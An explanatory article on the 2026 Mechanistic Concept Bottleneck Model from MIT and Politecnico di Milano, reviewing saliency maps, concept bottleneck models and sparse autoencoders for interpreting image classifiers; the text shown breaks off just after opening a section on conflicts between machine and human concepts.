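# The 2026 MIT concept bottleneck method for explaining AI predictions

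## What the researchers announced and how a concept bottleneck works

The Mechanistic Concept Bottleneck Model (M-CBM) is a method for rebuilding a trained image classifier so that it bases its predictions on visual properties with plain-language names, such as "black mask across eyes" for a bird. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Politecnico di Milano presented it in March 2026. It is a form of explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to show people why a model gave a particular answer. Most earlier concept bottleneck methods started from a list of properties that a person or a language model had written in advance. M-CBM takes its properties from the classifier itself, on the premise that a network trained to tell 200 bird species apart has probably learned many of the distinctions the task needs.

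### The announcement

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) described the method in a preprint dated 7 March 2026, then appeared at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Antonio De Santis, the lead author, is a graduate student in Milan who did the work while visiting MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Schrasing Tong completed a doctorate at MIT in 2026, Marco Brambilla is a professor of computer science and engineering in Milan, and Lalana Kagal, the senior author, is a principal research scientist at CSAIL. The Progetto Rocca fellowship paid for De Santis's visit. The Italian research ministry, the space company Thales Alenia Space and the European Union's NextGenerationEU programme also provided funding.

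Two days after the preprint, the MIT News article *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* presented the work as a way to help people decide whether to trust a model in safety-critical settings such as health care and autonomous driving. The Jordan News article *New Research Aims to Understand AI Reasoning and Open Its "Black Box"*, which relayed a report from the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, framed the work in much the same way. Its examples were a doctor who needs to know which features made a model suspect a disease, and engineers who need to know which patterns led a car's system to identify a pedestrian.

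The experiments are narrower than the news coverage suggests. One of the paper's three image collections shows skin lesions, a medical task, but the paper contains no driving experiment. MIT News also wrote that the technique can convert any pretrained vision model, but the main tests of M-CBM use two sizes of a single network family, ResNet. The article says the model is restricted to five concepts for each prediction. In the paper, five is an average, and those five concepts account for 95% of the evidence weighed for or against a class. De Santis told MIT News that black-box models still outperform the new one.

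### What makes a classifier a black box

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species. The networks in this work do this in two stages. First, the backbone, by far the larger part of the network, turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. De Santis and colleagues used a network with 512 features for birds and networks with 2,048 for skin lesions and everyday objects. Then, for each class, a final layer multiplies every feature by a weight learned for that class and adds up the products. The network picks the class with the highest total.

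Anyone with access to the network can print those 512 numbers, but they come without meanings. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a network's state as a point in a space whose axes are things like pixel values and the activations of single units, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts like "striped" or "curly". An interpretation is a mapping from the first space to the second, and nobody should expect it to be perfect.

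Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, used "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that a company keeps secret. Only the first meaning applies here, since the M-CBM researchers could inspect every weight of the networks they worked on.

### Explaining a finished model

One response is to analyse the network after training. This is practical because the owner of a classifier that works well does not have to change it.

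The most familiar tool for explaining image predictions is the saliency map. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explainable AI in computer vision, defines it as a picture of the regions most important to a model's prediction. A common method calculates, for each pixel, how much a small change would alter the score for one class, and highlights the pixels with a large effect. Other methods alter parts of the image and record how the prediction changes.

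A saliency map shows where in an image the network found evidence, but not how it used that evidence. Rudin showed two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they looked essentially the same. It can also be unclear which comparison a map explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat.

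Kim and colleagues tested whether people can read saliency maps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network had relied on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the object and the caption had each mattered. The workers identified the more important one only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment was small, with three classes and two types of map, but its results are discouraging for saliency maps.

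Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a more technical criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They found that some methods produce maps that depend neither on the trained model nor on the process that generated the data, and they compared the result to edge detection, which needs no model. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of tasks had confounded these tests, so some of the failures may be artifacts of the tasks. Their objection weakens the case against particular methods but does little to restore confidence in the maps, because they also concluded that evaluating them by anything better than ad hoc visual inspection remains a fundamental challenge.

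Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced, get closer to the way people talk about pictures. To ask whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, an analyst:

1. collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs;
2. runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer;
3. fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets, and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the vector for "striped";
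4. calculates, for every zebra photograph, whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score.

The share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise measures how sensitive the zebra prediction is to the concept. Since even a random set of pictures yields some vector, the researchers repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and discarded concepts whose results they could not distinguish from chance. The stripes concept passed this test for zebras. Using only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that one network relied on arms to recognise dumbbells.

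The analyst still has to think of the concept first. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors for one concept can give conflicting results at different layers, be entangled with other concepts, and depend on where in the image the concept appears. The network may also never have learned the concept in a usable form. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used linear probes to read bird attributes from an ordinary bird classifier, and the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong. Models trained on the attributes from the start got about 3% wrong.

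Rudin objects to any explanation that is separate from the model, because it must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misrepresent how the model makes them. For example, if a tool predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, an approximation of it may wrongly suggest that it uses race, because race correlates with both. This argument applies most strongly to explanations that are second models built to imitate the first. A gradient map comes from the network's own calculations, and its greater weakness is that it leaves out nearly everything a user would want to know.

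### Building the explanation into the model

Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can understand in the first place. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers, that full interpretability is often impractical for inputs as complex as images. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is partly interpretable, because people can inspect how it gets from concepts to an answer but not how it gets from pixels to concepts.

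In 2009, researchers were already recognising faces and animals from attributes that people had specified, but neural networks trained to go directly from pixels to answers later overtook this approach in accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived it with modern networks and named it the concept bottleneck. Interest has grown quickly since then. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

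Formally, a CBM is two functions applied in sequence. The first, g, takes a picture x and returns k scores, one for each concept. The second, f, takes only those k scores and returns a score for each class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In most CBMs, g is a deep network and f is simple, often a single layer of weights. A concept score can be any number. It is positive when the model predicts that the concept is more likely present than absent, and negative when it predicts the reverse. A standard formula converts the score to a probability (a score of 2 becomes about 88%).

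Koh and colleagues trained the two functions in three ways. They trained them separately, with f learning from the true concept labels; in sequence, with f learning from the scores that g produces; and jointly, with g's scores able to depart slightly from the concept labels if that improved the final prediction. The joint version misclassified 19.9% of bird pictures and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the sequential and joint versions had slightly lower error than the ordinary network. How much a bottleneck reduces accuracy depends a good deal on whether the concepts suit the task, and the x-ray concepts were ones that radiologists use for grading.

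The design assumes that the class y is independent of the picture x given the concepts c, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. Someone who knew all the concept values could not improve a guess at the class by looking at the photograph. If two species differ only in leg colour and no concept on the list mentions legs, the model must either confuse the two birds or encode leg colour in the exact values of other concepts. Researchers call this encoding information leakage, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat it as a known weakness of the whole family of models.

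### A small example

For example, a classifier might have two classes, great grey shrike and mockingbird, and three concepts. The numbers below are invented. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class.

| Concept | Score | Weight, shrike | Contribution, shrike | Weight, mockingbird | Contribution, mockingbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black mask across eyes | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
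| white wingbars on gray wings | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| hooked bill | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | | **3.1** | | **−1.1** |

The model answers "shrike" because of the mask. The wingbars slightly favour the mockingbird. The apparent lack of a hooked bill counts against the shrike and also for the mockingbird, because multiplying two negatives gives a positive. The table shows all of the model's reasoning after the concept scores.

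Now suppose a birdwatcher sees that the "mask" is the shadow of a twig and changes its score from 2.0 to −2.0, a correction called an intervention. The shrike total falls to −2.9 and the mockingbird total rises to 3.7, so the model's answer changes from shrike to mockingbird. An ordinary classifier can't be corrected this way, since it has no number that stands for the mask.

Koh and colleagues give two cautions about interventions. Changing a score shows how the model responds, but it doesn't establish cause and effect in the world. Swelling, for example, can help a model predict arthritis without causing arthritis. An intervention also means little unless the score tracks the concept in its label. Every CBM, including M-CBM, is vulnerable to this problem because g is still a network that nobody can interpret. If the "mask" score actually responded to snowy backgrounds, the table would not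 reveal the error.

### What M-CBM changes

M-CBM combines the two approaches. It analyses a finished network to find concepts, then builds a new classifier that must base its predictions on them. Andreas Hotho of the University of Würzburg, who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that this offers a path to explanations more faithful to the model. The concepts come from the original network, but the layers that score and weigh them are new. If the original network and the new classifier would label an image differently, the explanation covers only the new classifier's answer.

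De Santis and colleagues tested the method on three standard collections:

- CUB, which Caltech distributes, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the backbone for it was a ResNet18, a fairly small image network.
- ISIC2018 has roughly 12,000 close-up images of pigmented skin lesions in seven classes, for which the researchers trained a larger ResNet50 themselves because they found no public one.
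- ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures of general subjects in 1,000 classes, and here they used a publicly available ResNet50.

The conversion takes four steps. First, a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the backbone's features from a few active units at a time, breaks those features into candidate concepts. Second, a multimodal language model, which reads images as well as text, uses pictures that strongly activate each unit to name it. Third, the same language model marks each concept as present or absent in a selected set of roughly a thousand pictures per concept. Finally, the researchers freeze the backbone, train a layer to predict those labels, and fit a sparse final layer of weights from concepts to classes, so that each prediction depends mostly on a few concepts.

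## Where earlier models got their concepts

Every concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and a way to detect each one in a picture. Knab and colleagues call choosing the concepts "semantics" and detecting them "grounding". Either can fail while the other works. "Blue-white veil" is a sensible concept for skin lesions, since dermatologists associate it with melanoma, but a detector with that label may respond to something else. An accurate detector for "feathers" doesn't help tell two gulls apart.

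Most methods before M-CBM worked top-down. Researchers chose a list of concepts, then trained or borrowed detectors for them. A bottom-up method finds recurring patterns in the data and names them afterwards. M-CBM starts bottom-up, but then trains new detectors to match the names. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes 11 papers from 2023 and 33 from 2024. They link the growth to language models and image-text models, which made it practical to obtain concepts on a large scale.

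### Labels from people

Koh and colleagues used labels that people had already attached to the pictures. For knee x-rays, these were ten graded measures, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For birds, they were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The researchers resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match its label. People have to label the training pictures, but not the new pictures given to the finished model.

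The bird labels are poor. A single crowdworker marked each photograph in Caltech's collection against 312 attributes. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then dropped attributes that few species had, leaving 112.

The vote introduced errors of its own. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-wide labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Some photographs don't show the bird's legs or tail. Males and females of one species can look different, and the vote discards the rarer look. Workers also made mistakes, such as marking tail attributes on a photograph that shows only a head.

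This casts doubt on how well the detectors work. A detector that responded only to what each photograph shows would match the species-wide labels about 82% of the time, but Koh and colleagues' detectors matched them about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a detector can score that high only by picking up cues to the species and predicting its typical attributes, whether or not they are visible. The true figure for a detector that responds only to what is visible is probably somewhat above 82%, since part of the disagreement is worker error. But when Saralajew and colleagues counted only the labels that workers were most sure of, agreement rose to only 84%.

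### Example pictures and a knowledge graph

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the need to label the training pictures with concepts. They froze the backbone and computed a concept activation vector c for each concept from 50 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. A new picture with features f(x) gets the score ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖², which measures how far its features lie in the direction of c.

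The example pictures can come from a different collection. For a skin-lesion classifier, the researchers took eight concepts from a separate dermatology collection whose pictures already had labels.

Borrowing works badly when the example pictures look unlike the ones in the task. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew every concept. They trained detectors on abstract patterns with the same colours and textures. The detectors were 98% accurate on such patterns but only 77% accurate on the shapes. The model still assigned every shape to the right class, because its final layer had adapted to the faulty scores. When the researchers replaced that layer with the correct rule for assigning classes from concepts, accuracy fell to 21%.

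Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a version that needs no example pictures. It takes its concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, using whatever is linked to a class by one of five relations: has, is a, part of, has the property, or made of. "Cat", for instance, yields whiskers and sharp claws. To detect these concepts in pictures, they used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers in one shared space, where a picture lies close to phrases that describe it. CLIP's numbers for "whiskers" serve as the direction for that concept.

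This version works only if CLIP is also the backbone. Its creators found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts, such as blue-whitish veils. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) argued in *Language in a Bottle* that databases like ConceptNet cover too little for very large collections or specialised tasks.

### Lists written by a language model

Yang and colleagues instead used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, to generate 500 sentences about each class. A smaller language model then split the sentences into short phrases. Their system, LaBo, picks a fixed number of these phrases per class using a two-part score. One part rewards phrases that match pictures of only a few classes, so a phrase that fits all 200 bird species equally well scores lowest on it. The other part rewards variety, so that LaBo doesn't pick ten wordings of "brown wings".

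LaBo scores a concept without a trained detector, by taking the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the picture and the phrase. The written descriptions contain useful knowledge. With one training picture per class, LaBo averaged 63% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 52% for a classifier trained directly on CLIP's features.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended the idea to backbones other than CLIP. They asked GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things people most often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates of other phrases, and phrases that CLIP scored as a poor match for every training picture.

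To train the detectors, they first had CLIP score every training picture against every phrase. They then trained a layer on top of the backbone so that each unit's outputs rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its phrase. For one concept, training maximises

sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Here q lists the unit's outputs for all the training pictures and p lists CLIP's scores for the same pictures. The researchers rescaled both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then cubed each entry so that the strongest matches count most. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. They discarded any concept whose value was below 0.45 on pictures held back from training. For ImageNet, all the filters together cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380.

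A detector trained this way learns CLIP's mistakes. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tried the method on their artificial shapes, the detectors got only 56% of concept labels right. When they instead trained the same detectors on correct labels with a random quarter flipped, accuracy was 98%. Random mistakes largely cancel out during training, but the detector learns consistent ones. For example, if the labelling model marks "boat" wherever there is water, the detector learns to respond to water. The test may exaggerate the problem for ordinary photographs, because geometric shapes on a white background are unlike most of the pictures CLIP learned from.

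### An object detector as a check

VLG-CBM (Vision-Language-Guided CBM), from 2024, checks the language model's list of concepts against the images. According to De Santis and colleagues, it uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches a picture for any phrase a user supplies. It labels concepts as present or absent, and the concept bottleneck layer trains on those labels.

To save computing time, the original method searches for a concept only in pictures of the classes assigned to that concept, which leaks information about the class. De Santis and colleagues therefore compared M-CBM with a modified version that searches every picture for every concept. They left this version out of the ImageNet comparison, where they estimated it would need about 300 days of processor time.

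An object detector can't fix a bad list of concepts. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, one of the modified version's main reasons was the absence of a "large black spider". For a melanoma, its top concept was "cancer", which nearly restates the diagnosis.

The marks can also look more accurate than they are. On the artificial shapes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. Detectors trained on its marks still got 85% of concept labels right, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture. But when the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes was applied to the detectors' output, it gave the right class only 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.

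### Concepts from CLIP's own features

DN-CBM ("discover-then-name"), also from 2024, works bottom-up and is the closest forerunner of M-CBM. De Santis and colleagues explain that it trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features and uses the autoencoder's units as the concept bottleneck layer. Each unit is named after the word with the nearest CLIP embedding, so nobody has to write a list of concepts for each task. The comparison with M-CBM used the same 4,096 or 8,192 units, depending on the version of CLIP, for birds, skin lesions and everyday objects.

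The nearest word can still be a poor description. DN-CBM's explanation for the shrike photograph included "kramer" and "flea", and its explanation for the melanoma consisted mainly of "magnesium" and "ted". De Santis and colleagues, who propose a competing method, printed only one such comparison for each collection, which is too few to show how often these failures happen. DN-CBM also requires CLIP as the backbone, so a hospital could not use it to find out what its own trained classifier had learned.

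### Two ways a ready-made concept fails

One of the two reasons De Santis and colleagues give for not fixing the concepts in advance is that the chosen concepts may not predict the class well enough. Saralajew and colleagues measured this for birds by training classifiers on the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, without the photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. Noise in the labels partly explains this low accuracy, so the figure is a rough guide to how well the attributes can predict the species, not a strict limit.

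Adding concepts helps only if someone can think of the right ones and put them into words. Oikarinen and colleagues note that two species of snake may differ in fine patterns that are hard to describe. To get around this problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor that uses the backbone's features directly to correct the concept-based prediction of the class. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts, so the explanation doesn't cover that part.

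The other reason is that a model may have no way to learn the concept from the pictures. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" in lists that language models had written for skin lesions. A photograph can't show how warm a lesion feels, and close-up pictures of skin don't contain medical reports. Other lists have included "spicy" and "loud". Language models produce such concepts because their descriptions of a disease or a dish cover more than its appearance.

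Such a concept can still affect the prediction, because CLIP scores any phrase, including "warm to the touch", against any picture. If that score correlates with redness, and redness helps with the diagnosis, the final layer may give the score weight. The user then reads that the lesion's warmth contributed to the answer, although the model had no information about warmth. Filters remove some of these phrases but not all. In the melanoma example, the Label-free model misdiagnosed the lesion, and its explanation listed the absence of "epidermis and dermis layers", which all skin has.

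### The case for concepts that experts already use

Most of these failures come from lists that nobody with knowledge of the task had checked. Experts can check concepts that they already use. If the knee model of Koh and colleagues predicts a bone spur, a radiologist can look for it on the x-ray. Koh and colleagues expected bottleneck models to suit medicine because doctors often already define a diagnosis by a standard set of signs.

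They also argued that the labels may be worth their cost. A new training case can require an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already examining an x-ray can add a few labels fairly cheaply. On the knee x-rays, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. The bottleneck model didn't reduce the amount of data needed for the bird photographs, so the benefit seems to depend on having good concepts.

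Results on skin lesions also provide some support. Using just eight dermatological concepts, the model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated malignant from benign lesions almost as well as the original network, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its weights also matched medical knowledge, as irregular streaks counted towards malignancy and regular ones against it. The gap was wider on a second set of images, at 0.736 against 0.821, so eight concepts may be enough for one set but not another. Oikarinen and colleagues, whose method does not need human labels, still recommend using them for medical datasets that have them.

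De Santis and colleagues reply that a fixed vocabulary leaves out anything experts have not yet noticed. They cite researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. That argument is strongest where machines already outperform people. But a newly discovered concept has no agreed name and no expert who knows how to check it. Knab and colleagues also point out that discovered sets often contain hundreds or thousands of features, which makes them hard to inspect.

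## Extracting concepts from the trained network

M-CBM extracts concepts from the features of a trained classifier. These concepts should predict the class better than predefined ones and be easier to detect, because the network already computes something close to them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from CLIP-like models for similar reasons.

A network may also have learned something that people don't know, as in Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' (2025) research on AlphaZero's chess concepts. But nobody has established that De Santis and colleagues' bird or skin-lesion classifiers outperform experts, and the team did not test whether people learned anything new from M-CBM's concepts.

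### Why single units are not enough

A single unit in the backbone often responds to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so the simplest approach of treating each of the backbone's 512 or 2,048 features as one concept fails. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes as the idea that models learn to represent more concepts than they have neurons.

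On this view a concept is a direction in the space of features, and most directions involve many units at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) writes the hypothesis as x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, where x is the list of features, each f is the direction of one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept in the current input. There are many more directions than features, but almost all the strengths are zero. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold a great many that are nearly at right angles. Measuring one concept then also picks up a little of the others, which does little harm if few are present at once. *Position* (2025) suggests that images meet this condition, since a whole collection may span many concepts but a single image often contains very few.

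Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about the brain. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes recordings of human brain cells that fired for one particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and the rival theory that populations of cells encode information jointly. It also describes experiments in which a model of vision had to represent each input with few active units and developed units that resembled simple cells in the visual cortex. A sparse autoencoder applies the same constraint to a trained network's features.

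### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one hidden layer. Its encoder turns the backbone's features a into a list of unit activations h, and its decoder tries to rebuild the features from h:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

W_E and W_D are tables of learned weights, and b_E and b_D are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a unit is either off or positive. Each unit has its own row in W_D, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt features â when it is active. Training minimises the average, over all training pictures, of

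‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the unit activations multiplied by a constant λ, so the loss rises as the units become more active. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy the features by spreading each picture over many units, and training would not favour units that each stand for one concept.

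As an example with invented numbers, suppose a backbone has only two features and three concepts lie along the directions (1, 0) for a red crown, (0, 1) for a hooked bill and (−0.6, −0.8) for webbed feet. The encoder and decoder both use these directions, b_D is zero, every entry of b_E is −0.2, and λ is 0.4.

A bird with a red crown has features (2.0, 0.2). Multiplying them by the three directions gives 2.0, 0.2 and −1.36. After the offset and the ReLU, h is (1.8, 0, 0), so only the crown unit is active. The decoder returns (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, for a loss of 0.80. With no offset, h would be (2.0, 0.2, 0) and the copy would be perfect, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.88. When λ is 0.4, the loss is therefore lower with one active unit than with a perfect copy. If λ were 0.1, the perfect copy would have the lower loss,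 at 0.22 against 0.26.

Webbed feet alone give features of (−1.2, −1.6), which activate only the third unit, again at 1.8. Two features can therefore represent three concepts, but the activations are weaker when concepts occur together. A bird with both a red crown and webbed feet has features equal to the sum of the two lists, (0.8, −1.4), and the corresponding units reach only 0.6 and 0.44.

### Settings and pruning

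De Santis and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each image collection:

| | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Hidden units, relative to features | 1× | 0.25× | 4× |
| Hidden units | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Penalty strength λ | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Average units active per picture | 7.66 | 17.14 | 39.23 |
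| Recovered loss before pruning | 89.49% | 99.58% | 97.74% |
| Recovered loss after pruning | 89.40% | 99.41% | 97.63% |
| Final concepts, with duplicates merged | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

Superposition would be a reason to give an autoencoder more units than the backbone has features, but only the ImageNet autoencoder has more. The one for skin lesions has a quarter as many units as features, so it can't be separating more concepts than the backbone has features. The directions it finds may still be easier to interpret than the backbone's original units. The researchers never went above four times the number of features, because they would have had to pay for a language model to name and label every extra concept. The language-model research they followed went up to 256 times.

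Recovered cross-entropy loss measures how much of the classifier's performance survives when it works from rebuilt features. Cross-entropy loss is high when a classifier gives the correct class a low probability. If L(a) is the loss with the original features, L(â) the loss with the rebuilt ones and L(0) the loss when every feature is zero, then

recovered loss = 1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

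For example, losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 6.0 give 1 − 0.5/5.0, or 90%. Scores on this scale tend to be high because 0% represents a classifier with no information about the picture. The 89% for birds is the lowest of the three, but the corresponding figure for accuracy was 98%. The classifier still usually picked the same species as before, probably with less confidence.

Many hidden units never activate for any training picture, and others activate very rarely. To remove them, the researchers counted the training pictures that activated each unit and deleted every unit below a cutoff. They chose the cutoff so that recovered loss would fall by no more than about 1%, and it fell by less than 0.2 percentage points in each collection.

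Some skin lesion diagnoses have few examples, so an average over all pictures could hide worse performance on the rare ones. Balanced accuracy is a better check because it gives each diagnosis equal weight. The rebuilt features preserved 96.84% of balanced accuracy both before and after pruning.

No single autoencoder configuration worked for all the datasets and backbones. De Santis and colleagues monitored reconstruction error, the number of active units, recovered loss and accuracy, and how often each unit was active. They also looked at the images that most strongly activated randomly selected units. When the other measures were good, most units seemed interpretable, but the researchers say nothing guarantees this. For this reason, they describe M-CBM as less plug-and-play than its competitors. A hospital converting its own classifier would need someone able to judge whether the autoencoder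 had worked.

### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

If the units were the network's own concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same features should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In an autoencoder with 131,000 units, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a sparse autoencoder is a useful way to break up a network's activity, but doesn't give a complete and universal list of the features the network uses.

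Image models show the same problem in a milder form. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, matched the units of separately trained autoencoders one to one and averaged the similarity of their directions, so that identical sets would score 1. On DINOv2, a large image model, autoencoders with an L1 penalty scored 0.71. TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest units active, scored 0.54. Two older decomposition methods scored above 0.92 but rebuilt the features much less accurately. M-CBM uses the L1 type, which Paulo and Belrose also found more stable. *FaCT* (2025) reports similar scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of an image classifier, but it compared autoencoders with different sparsity settings rather than different seeds.

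The units that matter most seem to be the ones that reappear across training runs. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compared five seeds on the image-text model SigLIP2 and found that the concepts with the most total activation matched almost perfectly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. Switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The GPT-2 results support M-CBM's pruning of rare units, though they come from text.

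Feature stability also depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 units could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. In the same study, statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features were stable. M-CBM's autoencoders average between 8 and 39 active units, but they are a different type and work on images, so these thresholds may not apply to them.

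De Santis and colleagues have not published this test for M-CBM. They averaged their accuracy results over three seeds but used the same concept labels each time, so the small variation they report doesn't include differences that rerunning the extraction step could cause. Nobody knows how many of the 278 bird concepts a new autoencoder would find.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual simple alternative, finds the perpendicular directions along which the features vary most. Sparse autoencoders are clearly better at reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the two methods on nine language models, allowing each method 64 coefficients per word fragment. On GPT-2, the standard autoencoder left 14% of the variance under study unexplained, while PCA left 36% even when it used the 64 largest coefficients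 for each fragment.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful units. Fel and colleagues tested this with 12 sets of artificial pictures, where each picture was a collage of four objects such as gems. They gave each method as many units as there were kinds of object and measured how well the best unit indicated whether an object was present. On features from a ResNet, the network family that M-CBM uses, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty was 81.7% accurate, PCA was 82.9% accurate, and independent component analysis, another classical method, was 83.7% accurate. None of these results is impressive, because with 20 kinds of object, a unit that never activated would be right 80% of the time.

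Fel and colleagues' own variant reached 96.3%. It requires each unit's direction to be a weighted average of features from real pictures, which keeps the directions close to the data. A slightly relaxed version raised stability on DINOv2 to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality compared with TopK. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) presents another variant with better stability and lower reconstruction error, and gives a theoretical account of why ordinary sparse autoencoders are unstable. M-CBM could probably use either variant, since its later steps need only a set of units and the pictures that activate them.

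Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions, while the other three types found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The test used 32 times as many units as dimensions, which made it harsher than M-CBM's situation, and it did not include the L1 type. The result still raises the possibility that concepts specific to a rare class are missing before pruning begins.

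Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models but held some of the weights at or near randomly chosen values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good at editing the model's behaviour. De Santis and colleagues judged their autoencoders by similar signs: accurate reconstruction, few active units and pictures that seemed to belong together. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that an autoencoder can pass such checks without having learned much about the network's own concepts.

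Autoencoders can separate properties that PCA combines. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a network trained on data from a particle detector. PCA merged two physical properties of the signal into one direction, while the autoencoder had separate units for them. However, the units did not isolate all the information in the full set of features.

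### When machine concepts and human concepts conflict

A direction can be real, stable and useful to the network without matching any concept on an expert's list. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study a case in which a concept missing from the list makes the known ones seem to contradict each other.

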